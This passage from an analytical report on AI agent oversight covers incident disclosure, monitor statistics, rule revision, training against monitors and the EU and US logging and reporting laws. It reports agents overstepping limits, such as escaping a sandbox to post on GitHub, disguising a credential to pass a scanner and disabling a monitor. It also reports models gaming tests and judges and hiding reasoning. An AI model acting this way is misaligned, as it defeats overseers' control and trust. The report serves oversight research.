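In another case, OpenAI used its records to decide whether a model could go back into use. The model was built to work on a task for hours or days, and had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), posted on 20 July, describes what happened when staff began to use the model.

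In one run, staff told the model to post results only in the company's chat application, but the model also had instructions from a public benchmark to post them on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them there. In another run, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so the model disguised the credential to get it through and openly described this in its comments to the user. The existing controls checked each action separately and did not detect what the actions achieved together, much as the purchasing company's check missed the split payment.

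OpenAI suspended access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs and built a monitor that examines the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI then recreated a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran the model in them with the new safeguards on. According to OpenAI, the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and staff judged all the misses to be low severity. OpenAI restored limited access based on these results.

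In a playback, the monitor reads the stored trace of the original run. The trace is certain to contain the misbehaviour, so the share that the monitor catches is easy to interpret. In a rerun, the model acts afresh, and OpenAI warns in a footnote that it may not repeat the original action because of chance and imperfect reconstruction. If it behaves well the second time, the monitor has nothing to catch. But a rerun can test whether the monitor interrupts a live session in time, and how the model reacts when it does.

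The two methods work best together. For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used playback, giving stored runs to a second model that reviews risky tool calls. In preliminary experiments, that second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

As published, the long-horizon test is modest evidence. OpenAI did not report the number of runs, detections or misses, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was or how much of it might be chance. The test situations came from known failures that OpenAI had used to design the safeguards. Success on them shows that the company had dealt with familiar problems, which is a sensible minimum before restoring access, but it is poor evidence about new ones. OpenAI accepts this limitation when it argues that testing must be combined with limited use and continued monitoring.

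The "low severity" label also deserves scrutiny. In one miss, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, which did no harm because it timed out. In another, it tried and failed to enter computing environments that belonged to other employees. These cases are minor if a governing body rates them by the damage done. But what the model attempted also matters when deciding what access to give it, because the next attempt might not time out. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the misses, since nobody could question the rating without them.

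On the day this post appeared, OpenAI's responders were tracing the connection between its agents and Hugging Face. The company had learnt to monitor whole runs in one part of its work, while ExploitGym ran without such monitoring in another. OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal programming work and gave less attention to research tests. The evidence from the first failure had reached the team responsible for that model, but the lesson had not yet reached everyone running agents with similar abilities.

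### OpenAI's reporting framework

The promise made after the wiki case led to OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September with six reports on earlier incidents. OpenAI uses "misalignment" for behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Under the procedure described in Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, any employee may flag a possible incident. The safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. They assign the case to one of three tracks.

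| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex; may involve notifying outsiders or a wider safety review | No fixed time |

The framework also sets out what each report will include. For example, OpenAI's later report on the two agents that weakened its internal monitoring covers what the agents had been asked to do, how they misread their instructions, how severe OpenAI judged the incidents to be, which fixes it had made or planned, and what it could not yet explain. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected each incident on the day it happened. OpenAI published its report within twelve business days, so in this case it met its longer target.

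The framework fixes some of what went wrong earlier in the year. An incident like the wiki can now be published even if nobody classifies it as a security breach. Staff who see something odd, as a team did in May, can send it to people whose job is to assess it. According to NDTV, the process is also meant to allow reports before anyone has fully explained the behaviour, which removes the reason Kwon gave for the delay over Medicare. Researchers and other developers can learn from concrete cases.

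The main objection to OpenAI's voluntary framework is that the company decides what to publish. Gulf News notes that outsiders will still have a limited view of the problems the company detects. NDTV reports OpenAI's own caution that the first six reports are incomplete and don't show how often such behaviour occurs or its full range of severity. Readers therefore can't tell whether a month with few reports had fewer incidents or whether OpenAI disclosed fewer of them. OpenAI could publish how many cases staff flagged, how many went into each track, and how many it decided not to disclose, which would answer much of this objection without revealing sensitive details.

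The deadlines are also weakest in the cases where they matter most. OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face attack would have gone into the track for larger investigations. The Medicare breach probably would have too, because it involved an outside organisation. Complex cases take longer to explain, and the affected party needs a warning well before the full explanation is ready. A short, fixed deadline for notifying that party, separate from the publication deadline, would suit these cases better. Kwon's promise to the inquiry points in this direction. On 18 September, the day after news of the framework reached Australia, one of the minister's staff was trying to work out from the two published targets whether OpenAI was about to reveal the breach.

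Staff also cannot flag what they do not see. According to CNA, METR looked in October at agents running inside OpenAI on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, and estimated that the company's monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of their traffic.

Other developers have had similar incidents. The Decoder cites METR as saying that Anthropic has described agents that escaped their restricted environments to cheat on tasks. It also reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. OpenAI said in September that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment found during training, testing and use.

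KBC reports that Anthropic told the Australian inquiry it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breach like OpenAI's of Australian government sites. The size of the search is reassuring only if the method can detect such breaches. OpenAI held the transcript of the Medicare breach for weeks without recognising that a breach had occurred. Anthropic could strengthen its result by planting examples of such breaches among the transcripts and publishing how many the search found.

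METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably through independent researchers. The Hugging Face investigation came close to this kind of investigation, but it covered only one week of one incident, and it took place at OpenAI's invitation and on terms that OpenAI had to accept. Neither the people who ran the wiki nor the Australian government could have started one themselves.

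## What should violation counts change, and can acting on them spoil the evidence?

Suppose the purchasing company's monitor flags 45 runs this month, up from 30 last month. The agent may be breaking more rules, but it may also have completed more runs, or the monitor may have covered more of them or raised more false alarms. If the company monitored all 5,000 runs last month and 9,000 of 10,000 this month, flags fell from 0.6% to 0.5% of monitored runs.

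Statisticians use the term exposure for the number of times an event could have happened. The number of runs is only a rough measure of exposure, because a run that just looks up an invoice can't break a payment limit. For that rule, the company should divide the violation count by the number of runs in which the agent tried to pay.

### Correcting for the monitor's errors

A monitor's sensitivity is the share of violating runs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean runs that it correctly leaves alone. The flags come from both groups of runs:

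Flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this equation for the true rate gives the corrected rate:

Corrected rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for results that depend on a language model's verdicts. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978.

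If the company's monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.8%, the corrected rate is (0.005 + 0.998 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.998 − 1), or about 0.38%, which is about 34 of the 9,000 monitored runs. The table shows the split these figures imply.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating runs | 27 | 7 | 34 |
| Clean runs | 18 | 8,948 | 8,966 |
| Total | 45 | 8,955 | 9,000 |

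Two in five flags are false alarms, even though the monitor wrongly flags only one clean run in 500. When violations are rare, a small error in the assumed specificity greatly changes the estimated number of violations. The same 45 flags would imply 45 violations at a specificity of 99.9%, but none at 99.5%, where false alarms would account for every flag.

Operators estimate both figures by asking people to label a set of runs and comparing the labels with the monitor's verdicts. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. Suppose reviewers labelled 100 violating runs, of which the monitor flagged 80, and 1,000 clean runs, of which it flagged 2. The 95% interval for the 9,000 runs would then be 0 to about 67 violations. With 10,000 labelled clean runs and 20 false alarms, it would narrow to between 16 and 56. In this example, labelling more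 clean runs improves the estimate more than labelling more violations, although reviewers would naturally rather study violations.

The labels may also stop being valid when the agent changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying one calibration to several models without justification, and shows that a small remaining bias can rank the worse model higher in a close comparison. The company should therefore label a fresh sample after each model change.

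No correction covers the 1,000 runs the monitor never saw. If they resembled the others, they would contain about four violations. But runs often go unmonitored for a reason that may also make them riskier, such as an unregistered route to a tool. On the monitor's evidence alone, the total for all 10,000 runs could be anywhere from 34 to 1,034. METR's estimate of OpenAI's monitoring coverage suggests that gaps of this size occur in practice. Reports to a governing body should therefore give coverage as a separate figure next to the corrected rate.

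### What zero observed violations can show

Reviewers could reduce the uncertainty about the 1,000 unmonitored runs by reading a random sample of them. If each run independently has probability ε of containing a violation, then n runs are all clean with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, which is the highest rate compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, 29 clean trials bound the rate below 10%, 299 below 1% and 2,995 below 0.1%. Finding no violations in a random sample of 300 runs would therefore lower the upper limit from 1,000 violating runs to about 10.

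This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every violation. If a monitor with 80% sensitivity flags nothing in n runs, the bound rises to 3/(0.8n), or 3.75/n.

The bound is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. A new agent with 30 clean runs has a bound of about 10%, but this doesn't mean it breaks a rule in one run out of ten. Drug regulators face the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that using the 3/n rule to assign frequencies can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

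*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies this reasoning to the decision to let an agent act without approval. The paper acknowledges that its threshold of ten clean approvals was chosen rather than derived. Ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. About 600 clean runs would lower that upper limit to 0.5%, but an agent failing at that rate would still average five failures per 1,000 unattended actions, with a 99.3% chance of at least one in the next 1,000.

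The paper also points out that every run in such a count has passed a human reviewer. If the reviewer rejected the agent's bad proposals, the clean record is evidence of the reviewer's skill, and promoting the agent removes the reviewer. The company should instead count violations in the agent's proposals before anyone reviews them.

The weakest assumption is that runs are independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested for correlations between failures in successive runs, across 19 combinations of agent and test condition. In the worst case, correlation reduced the effective sample size by about 13%, so 300 runs would be as informative as about 261 independent ones. This is reassuring for tests run one after another, but runs in live use can influence each other in ways this check would miss, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. A model update can also change every run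 at once, so 3,000 clean runs with the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

### From a finding to a changed rule

Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a way to connect such figures to an agent's rules. A Policy Card is a file that people and software can both read. It lists what the agent may do, what it must not do and what it must refer to a person, along with the fields to log, the targets to meet and the procedure for changing the card. Mavračić describes a cycle with three phases:

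1. **Declare.** Software checks that the card is complete and consistent, and a registry stores its version number and hash. Any change creates a new version that needs fresh approval.
2. **Do.** The agent works under the card, while software applies the rules and records each decision.
3. **Audit.** Software replays the logged events and compares them with the card's rules and targets. A violation triggers an incident report.

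This resembles the plan-do-check-act cycle from quality management but has no separate phase for acting on the findings. The card's change-management section covers that step, with required approvals and a plan for backing out of a bad change.

Mavračić's sample card for a bank's payment agent sets a target of at most 1% of payment attempts violating the policy over 30 days. The purchasing agent's 0.38% would meet this target if it were a share of payment attempts. But a 1% rate allows 100 violations in 10,000 attempts, and one of them could be serious. The card therefore also lists events that trigger an immediate review however rare they are, such as a payment to a party under sanctions. This division is sensible because a low average does not make a grave violation acceptable. *R-BED* likewise holds that a small expected value never justifies a prohibited or irreversible harm.

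The response should depend on the likely cause as well as the number of violations. The purchasing company has at least four options.

| Finding | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The check allowed something that staff meant to forbid | Rewrite the rule | Apply the €1,000 limit to each invoice |
| A risk score flags too many harmless payments | Move the threshold | Escalate at a score of 0.8 instead of 0.7 |
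| The agent misuses access that it rarely needs | Narrow its permissions | Let it pay only existing suppliers |
| A serious violation has no known cause | Suspend the agent | Withdraw the payment tool during an investigation |

Only the threshold depends mainly on a rate. One well-documented run was enough to show that the limit on single payments was too narrow.

Blocked attempts are particularly easy to misread because they may result from a bad rule as well as a bad agent. Mavračić's sample card for a medical triage assistant includes a useful test: clinicians should judge at least 90% of the assistant's escalations worthwhile. If the purchasing company's managers later approved 54 of 60 blocked payments, the limit would probably be too low. If they refused most, the problem would more likely be the agent or its instructions.

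The agent's next action is also informative. An agent that asks for approval after a refusal is working within an awkward rule, whereas one that splits the payment is getting around it. Some agents keep hitting a limit because nobody could complete the task within the rules, as with the impossible tasks that OpenAI mistakenly set in its hacking test.

Mavračić checked the sample cards against the format but reports no trial of an agent working under them, so there is no evidence yet that the full cycle reduces violations. Nian and colleagues tested one part of the cycle, a gate that enforces rules, and Besanson tested another by running an audit program on simulated traces. The step from evidence to a better rule is the least tested, although recent work on replay has begun to address it.

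### Replaying a revised rule on old traces

Before adopting a limit per invoice, the company can apply the new check to its stored traces. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, set out what such a replay can establish. Software follows each old run up to the first point at which the new rule would have acted differently. Each run then falls into one of three groups:

- **Agree.** The old and new rules never differ, so the recorded outcome stands.
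- **Stop.** The new rule would have ended the run. The operator must decide in advance how to value a stopped run, for instance as a failed task plus any harm already done.
- **Continue.** The new rule would have changed what happened without ending the run, as when it refuses an action and lets the agent try again. The log has no record of what would have followed.

The purchasing run belongs to the "continue" group. The invoice rule would have blocked the second €700 payment, but the trace can't show what the agent would have tried next. The agent had already responded to one refusal by splitting the payment, so the company shouldn't assume a second refusal would have stopped it.

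Even when a rule would stop a run, it can be hard to tell whether stopping it would prevent harm. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a monitor gives four successive tool calls risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and a new rule would stop the run at any score above 0.94. The rule would have prevented harm done by the fourth call but not harm done by the second. A log that records only that harm occurred somewhere in the run doesn't show which call did it. In their experiments, omitting the harm at each step from the log raised the highest harm rate consistent with the log by up to 2.5 times.

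Zhao and colleagues also tested two rules that let an agent retry after a refusal, using a computer isolated for the experiment. A log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide whether either rule was acceptable. They then restored each blocked run to its saved state at the point of refusal and reran only what came after. This led to the same decisions as live tests and took half the agent calls that a suitably sized live test would have needed. A company that wants to do this has to save those states before it knows which rule it will revise.

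Replay assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent does not know about the new rule. Its predictions failed in a test where the researchers told the agent about the rule. This is a problem for using replay with Policy Cards, because Mavračić wants agents to read their own cards. If the company plans to tell its agent about the invoice limit, it should rerun some tasks with the new instructions instead of relying on old traces.

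Replay also works better for tightening a rule than for loosening one. The company could count the blocked payments that a €2,000 limit would have let through, but the log has no record of what would have happened if they had gone through.

Even with these limits, replay is an easy way to find a new rule's unintended harms. If the invoice limit would have blocked 12 split payments but also 200 legitimate instalments, the finance staff may want an exception for instalments. They should record the rule's version with every result, because a stricter rule can raise the number of violations even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. To compare two months fairly, the company has to apply the same version to both.

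### When a monitor's verdict becomes a training target

A developer can use violation records to change the agent as well as its rules. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn high rewards more likely. Penalizing each flagged violation may teach the model to follow the rule, but it may also teach it to break the rule in ways the monitor misses.

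Flag counts can fall by the same amount whether training reduces violations or only makes them harder to detect. Suppose training leaves the 34 violations unchanged but cuts the monitor's sensitivity from 80% to 20%. Flags would fall from 45 to about 25. An analyst who still used the old sensitivity would estimate about 9 violations and conclude that training had removed most of the original 34.

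In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) cite a March 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which found that penalising a model for what a monitor saw in its written reasoning could fail to stop the misbehaviour and lead the model to obscure its reasoning. Wong and colleagues instead studied monitors that check a model's outputs or internal activity. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems that it could pass by replacing the tests. A larger model judged each answer, and the training penalised those it considered cheating. Most training runs still ended with a model that cheated.

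The cheating answers also changed: 29% had explanations after the code with the judge, compared with 5% without it, and the share with printed, labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Both features made the judge slightly more likely to miss the cheating, but the correlations were very weak (about −0.03), so the features explain only a small part of its failures.

The same study also tested simulated monitors whose errors were random. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than realistic monitors that had scored at least as high before training. A model can learn to exploit a monitor's consistent errors, but not random ones. A monitor's accuracy on old runs is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work once it is part of the reward.

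*Reports as training signals.* A judge that accepts reports of success without checking the records creates a similar risk. As Yang and colleagues point out, it rewards the report instead of the work. For example, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to simulate software environments by predicting what a tool would return, with a judge model scoring the predictions. The simulator learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

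In response, the developers based part of the reward on a program that marked some predictions right or wrong, told the judge to require an exact match where only one answer was possible, and showed the judge only the prediction. They describe these changes as effective but don't report how much each one helped. The simulator's behaviour is consistent with Tang and colleagues' suggestion that training may reward answers for sounding complete, although the simulator was not an agent reporting on its own work.

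Some judges are less susceptible to persuasion. Yang and colleagues cite tests with a GPT-4 model as judge, in which persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons. Because judges differ, an operator needs to test its own, for example by adding an assurance of success to failed runs and checking whether their scores rise.

### Keeping reasoning text out of the reward

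A model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, is useful to a monitor partly because nothing in training rewards the model for making it look good. OpenAI says it aims to keep this text from the automated graders that set rewards, but *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that some graders had received it during the training of several models. The company's analyses found no clear reduction in how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from the reasoning. OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept its policy. An earlier OpenAI study, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, had found that reinforcement learning at current scales did not appear to make reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor.

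OpenAI showed a draft of the disclosure to Redwood Research, which published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and judged that its evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have raised.

The remaining concern is that training could suppress rare but important admissions. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose that in 0.1% of those attempts the model mentioned a harmful goal and the grader lowered its score for doing so. That would be only 15 attempts in a million, but training at this scale might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. OpenAI's general measure of monitorability could stay constant while the most valuable evidence disappeared. The reviewer put the chance of this at roughly 3%. But the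 review also found that OpenAI's evidence would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively, because OpenAI had withheld some of the information needed to check it.

A policy against grading the reasoning can fail by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error during the training of Anthropic's Mythos exposed about 8% of the reasoning texts to the reward, and went unnoticed long enough to affect two other models. OpenAI built software that scans training runs for such exposure and found cases of its own. An auditor who wants to rely on an agent's reasoning text therefore needs evidence about the model's training as well as the log of the run.

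Keeping the text away from graders may not be enough. Redwood's review notes that rewarding a model's final outputs can also change its reasoning, and that a new model trained on an older model's outputs may inherit the older model's habits.

### Staff who are judged by the count

People judged on violations can also lower the count or rate without falsifying records. A manager whose bonus depends on a low number of violations can improve the agent, but it is easier to narrow the monitor's scope or leave ambiguous cases open. Splitting one long task into ten runs would also lower the violation rate, because the same violations would be divided by more runs.

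Some of the targets in Mavračić's sample cards could have this effect. The bank's card sets a target for staff to handle 95% of escalations within a time limit, which managers could meet by approving requests without reading them. The triage card's target for the share of warranted escalations would not detect this, because it measures whether the assistant was right to ask, not whether the manager's answer was sound. A reviewer from outside the team should therefore recheck a random sample of the managers' decisions.

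Counts that rely on voluntary reports are the most prone to under-reporting. Drug regulators have long dealt with this problem, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that their guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to estimate how common a side effect is. *Missing data as data* notes that if nobody reports a burglary, that is much stronger evidence that none occurred when 99% of the population has answered than when 10% has. A governing body that receives no reports about an agent should likewise ask how many teams replied and what would happen to a team that reported a problem.

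There is little evidence on how staff behave in companies that run AI agents, so the best protection is to avoid relying on their candour. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should control the monitor and the definition of a violation. Teams should also get credit for reporting problems early. Otherwise, a new monitor that finds more violations will look like a failure, and the team will have reason to regret installing it.

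### The case for training on the evidence anyway

If a developer never trained on violation records, the agent would keep repeating known mistakes. Gates can block some of these, but each new gate adds delay and false alarms, and no gate covers every route to a mistake. Training can also reduce a tendency that shows up in many situations, whereas a rule usually addresses only one situation.

The experiments by Wong and colleagues support using monitor signals carefully more than they support avoiding them. When they applied their findings to medical chat and biography-writing tasks, better monitors reduced cheating, in some cases to its level before training. Adding easier problems also helped. Stronger signals from the monitor suppressed more cheating but also made evasion more frequent, so developers can't solve the problem just by increasing the penalty. The experiments used a small model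 that wrote no reasoning before its answers, and the results may not hold for the most capable agents.

The choice of evidence to train on probably matters more than the decision to train. Verified outcomes make safer rewards because a bank's record of two debits is much harder for an agent to influence than a judge's opinion of its closing message. But they don't cover the many rules about what the agent read or whom it asked. For those, the developer could train with one monitor and keep another, built on different data and methods, only for measurement. The second monitor needs its own checks, since the two can share a blind spot and a model that learns to evade one may evade both.

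People should therefore label a random sample of runs after each round of training, including runs that neither monitor flagged. This would reveal the fall in sensitivity from 80% to 20% in the earlier example, which the flag counts alone could not. The sample must be large when violations are rare. At a rate of 0.38%, reviewers would have to read about 2,600 runs to expect ten violations. Planting known violations among the runs reduces that work, provided they resemble the ones the agent commits.

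## What must be logged, kept and reported by law?

Much of the evidence described so far exists because a company chose to keep it. A law can require a company to log events and keep the records, to report certain events to an authority, or to let outsiders audit the records. European rules are most detailed on logging, while American state laws on the most capable AI models mainly concern reporting.

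### Which agents are high-risk?

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a third-party safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists that annex's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Agents have no category of their own, so they are classified by the same rules. An agent that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, while one that pays invoices is not.

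The provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, sets the system's intended purpose through its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this to general-purpose products. If a vendor presents an agent as suitable for almost any office task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the agent as high-risk. It would do so even if the terms of service banned use in recruitment, if the vendor's brochure showed the agent sorting CVs. The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

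Splitting a job among several agents doesn't avoid the classification either. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines call for assessing complex and agentic systems as a whole. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but Cuatrecasas notes that the exemption doesn't apply when a system's output combines with those of other systems to materially influence an individual decision. Having a person approve the result doesn't remove the classification.

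### Who must log, and for how long?

Five articles of the AI Act matter most for execution evidence. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, like the purchasing company.

| Article | Who owes the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
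| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system's use, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and pass on serious incidents |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

Article 12 lists mandatory log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Logs for every other high-risk system must record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring after release, and monitoring by the deployer. Engineers have to work out the fields for these systems, and may leave out one that a rule depends on.

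*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors isn't enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from confused roles or poor oversight. For example, a record that a manager clicked "approve" doesn't show whether the manager saw the invoice. The argument is a good reason to log what the reviewer saw, but it is less convincing as a statement of the law, because Article 12 leaves open which events are relevant.

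Article 12 also doesn't require signatures, hash chains or a copy held by a third party. The provider and the deployer each keep the logs they control. If the vendor holds all the logs, the deployer may have none to keep and needs a contract that gives it access to them.

Logs must be kept for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. The 90-day default in Microsoft's governance toolkit would be too short for a high-risk system. Even six months can be too short, since OpenAI's review of its old runs went back about 11 months.

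### Incident reports and inspections

Article 72 requires the provider to follow a monitoring plan and to check continuously whether the system still complies. If this reveals a serious incident, Article 73 applies. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

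The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete first report, so wanting to understand the facts first, the reason OpenAI gave for its delay over Medicare, does not justify missing the deadline. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days.

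A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authority. Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Immediately overwriting an agent's faulty configuration could break this rule, so the provider should save a copy of the system's state first.

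Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. An intrusion by a research agent outside that category would not trigger it, however serious the damage. Article 55 separately requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (the most capable models) to report serious incidents.

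Even when logging and reporting are required, an outsider might never check the records. For most uses in Annex III, providers assess their own compliance. Outside assessment applies mainly to some biometric systems and to products that already needed it. Authorities can demand the logs, but they don't routinely examine every system.

The EU gave its AI Office stronger powers in the 2026 Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act. The Office supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider, and receives serious-incident reports for the high-risk ones. Under the published text, it may enter premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to retain data. It may also appoint independent auditors, and fine a company that resists an inspection up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. METR's investigators had none of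 these powers when they examined the Hugging Face attack. The Office can use its powers only to enforce the AI Act, so it has no general right to investigate every agent incident.

### When the European duties apply

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including Articles 12, 19 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The recitals attribute the postponement to delays in preparing the technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that would supervise and assess the systems.

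It is less clear when providers must start reporting under Article 73. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives an application date of 2 August 2026, because the article is in a chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems apply later. The most natural reading is that providers owe no reports until those rules apply, although the amended list of dates does not state this.

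High-risk systems already in use on the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether replacing an agent's language model every few months counts as a significant design change. If it does, few agents will stay exempt for long.

### What the two logging standards add

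Two standards are meant to turn Article 12 into engineering requirements. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 24970 as the international technical specification and prEN 18229-1 as a European draft that builds on it and links it to the AI Act. If the Commission cites the finished European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

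VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970. That draft calls for logging during normal operation, when automated monitoring detects something, and when a person intervenes. Error entries should include the failed operation, any retries, and how the system escalated or recovered. The draft also requires rules on who may read, write or delete logs. It sets no fixed schema, so two companies that follow it could produce incompatible logs.

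The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is more specific about what logs should achieve. Traceability under Article 12 means being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is narrower than the auditability that Nian and colleagues describe. For example, an agent could stay within its intended purpose of paying invoices and still break the company's €1,000 limit.

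The draft's definition of an event also includes an expected change that did not happen, such as an approval that never arrived. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires the provider to keep the logs until somebody could identify the harm and trace its cause, which may take much longer than six months. But it counts damage to property as harm only if the damage can lead to injury or interfere with fundamental rights, so a duplicate payment to a supplier would rarely count.

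ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft by June 2026, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in a European catalogue of standards, still gave that status in mid-November. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project page, refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but lists the European version as a final draft. The international text may have been published by December 2026, but neither listing confirms it. The other standard, prEN 18229-1, entered public enquiry on 28 May 2026 and was still a draft in December, so its wording could change. CEN plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, which would give providers about six months to apply the final text before the first high-risk duties begin.

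### American state laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines by the very large amount of computation used in training. It does not require them to keep a trace of every agent run. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds of incident:

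- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

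The Medicare breach caused no known injury, so it would probably not have counted. The case of the agent that removed a monitor and then denied doing so comes closer, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that it did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. These definitions focus on extreme outcomes and would exclude many incidents that developers and regulators could learn from.

SB 53 also requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal model use. They must publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors, but SB 53 does not require an independent audit. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, which preserves safety documents but not execution traces.

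New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours after a developer determines that a safety incident has occurred. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the Act's effective date as 1 January 2027. Like California's law, the final version centres on published frameworks and incident reports rather than audits. In both states the developer is the first to judge whether an event counts as an incident, so a short deadline helps little if nobody recognises the event in the logs. Developers should check the reporting and audit terms of Illinois's SB 315 separately, because compliance in California or New York may not satisfy it.

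The 2025 text of California's bill AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. The registry would help companies check auditors before hiring them, but the bill would not require any company to hire an auditor or give auditors a right to see logs.

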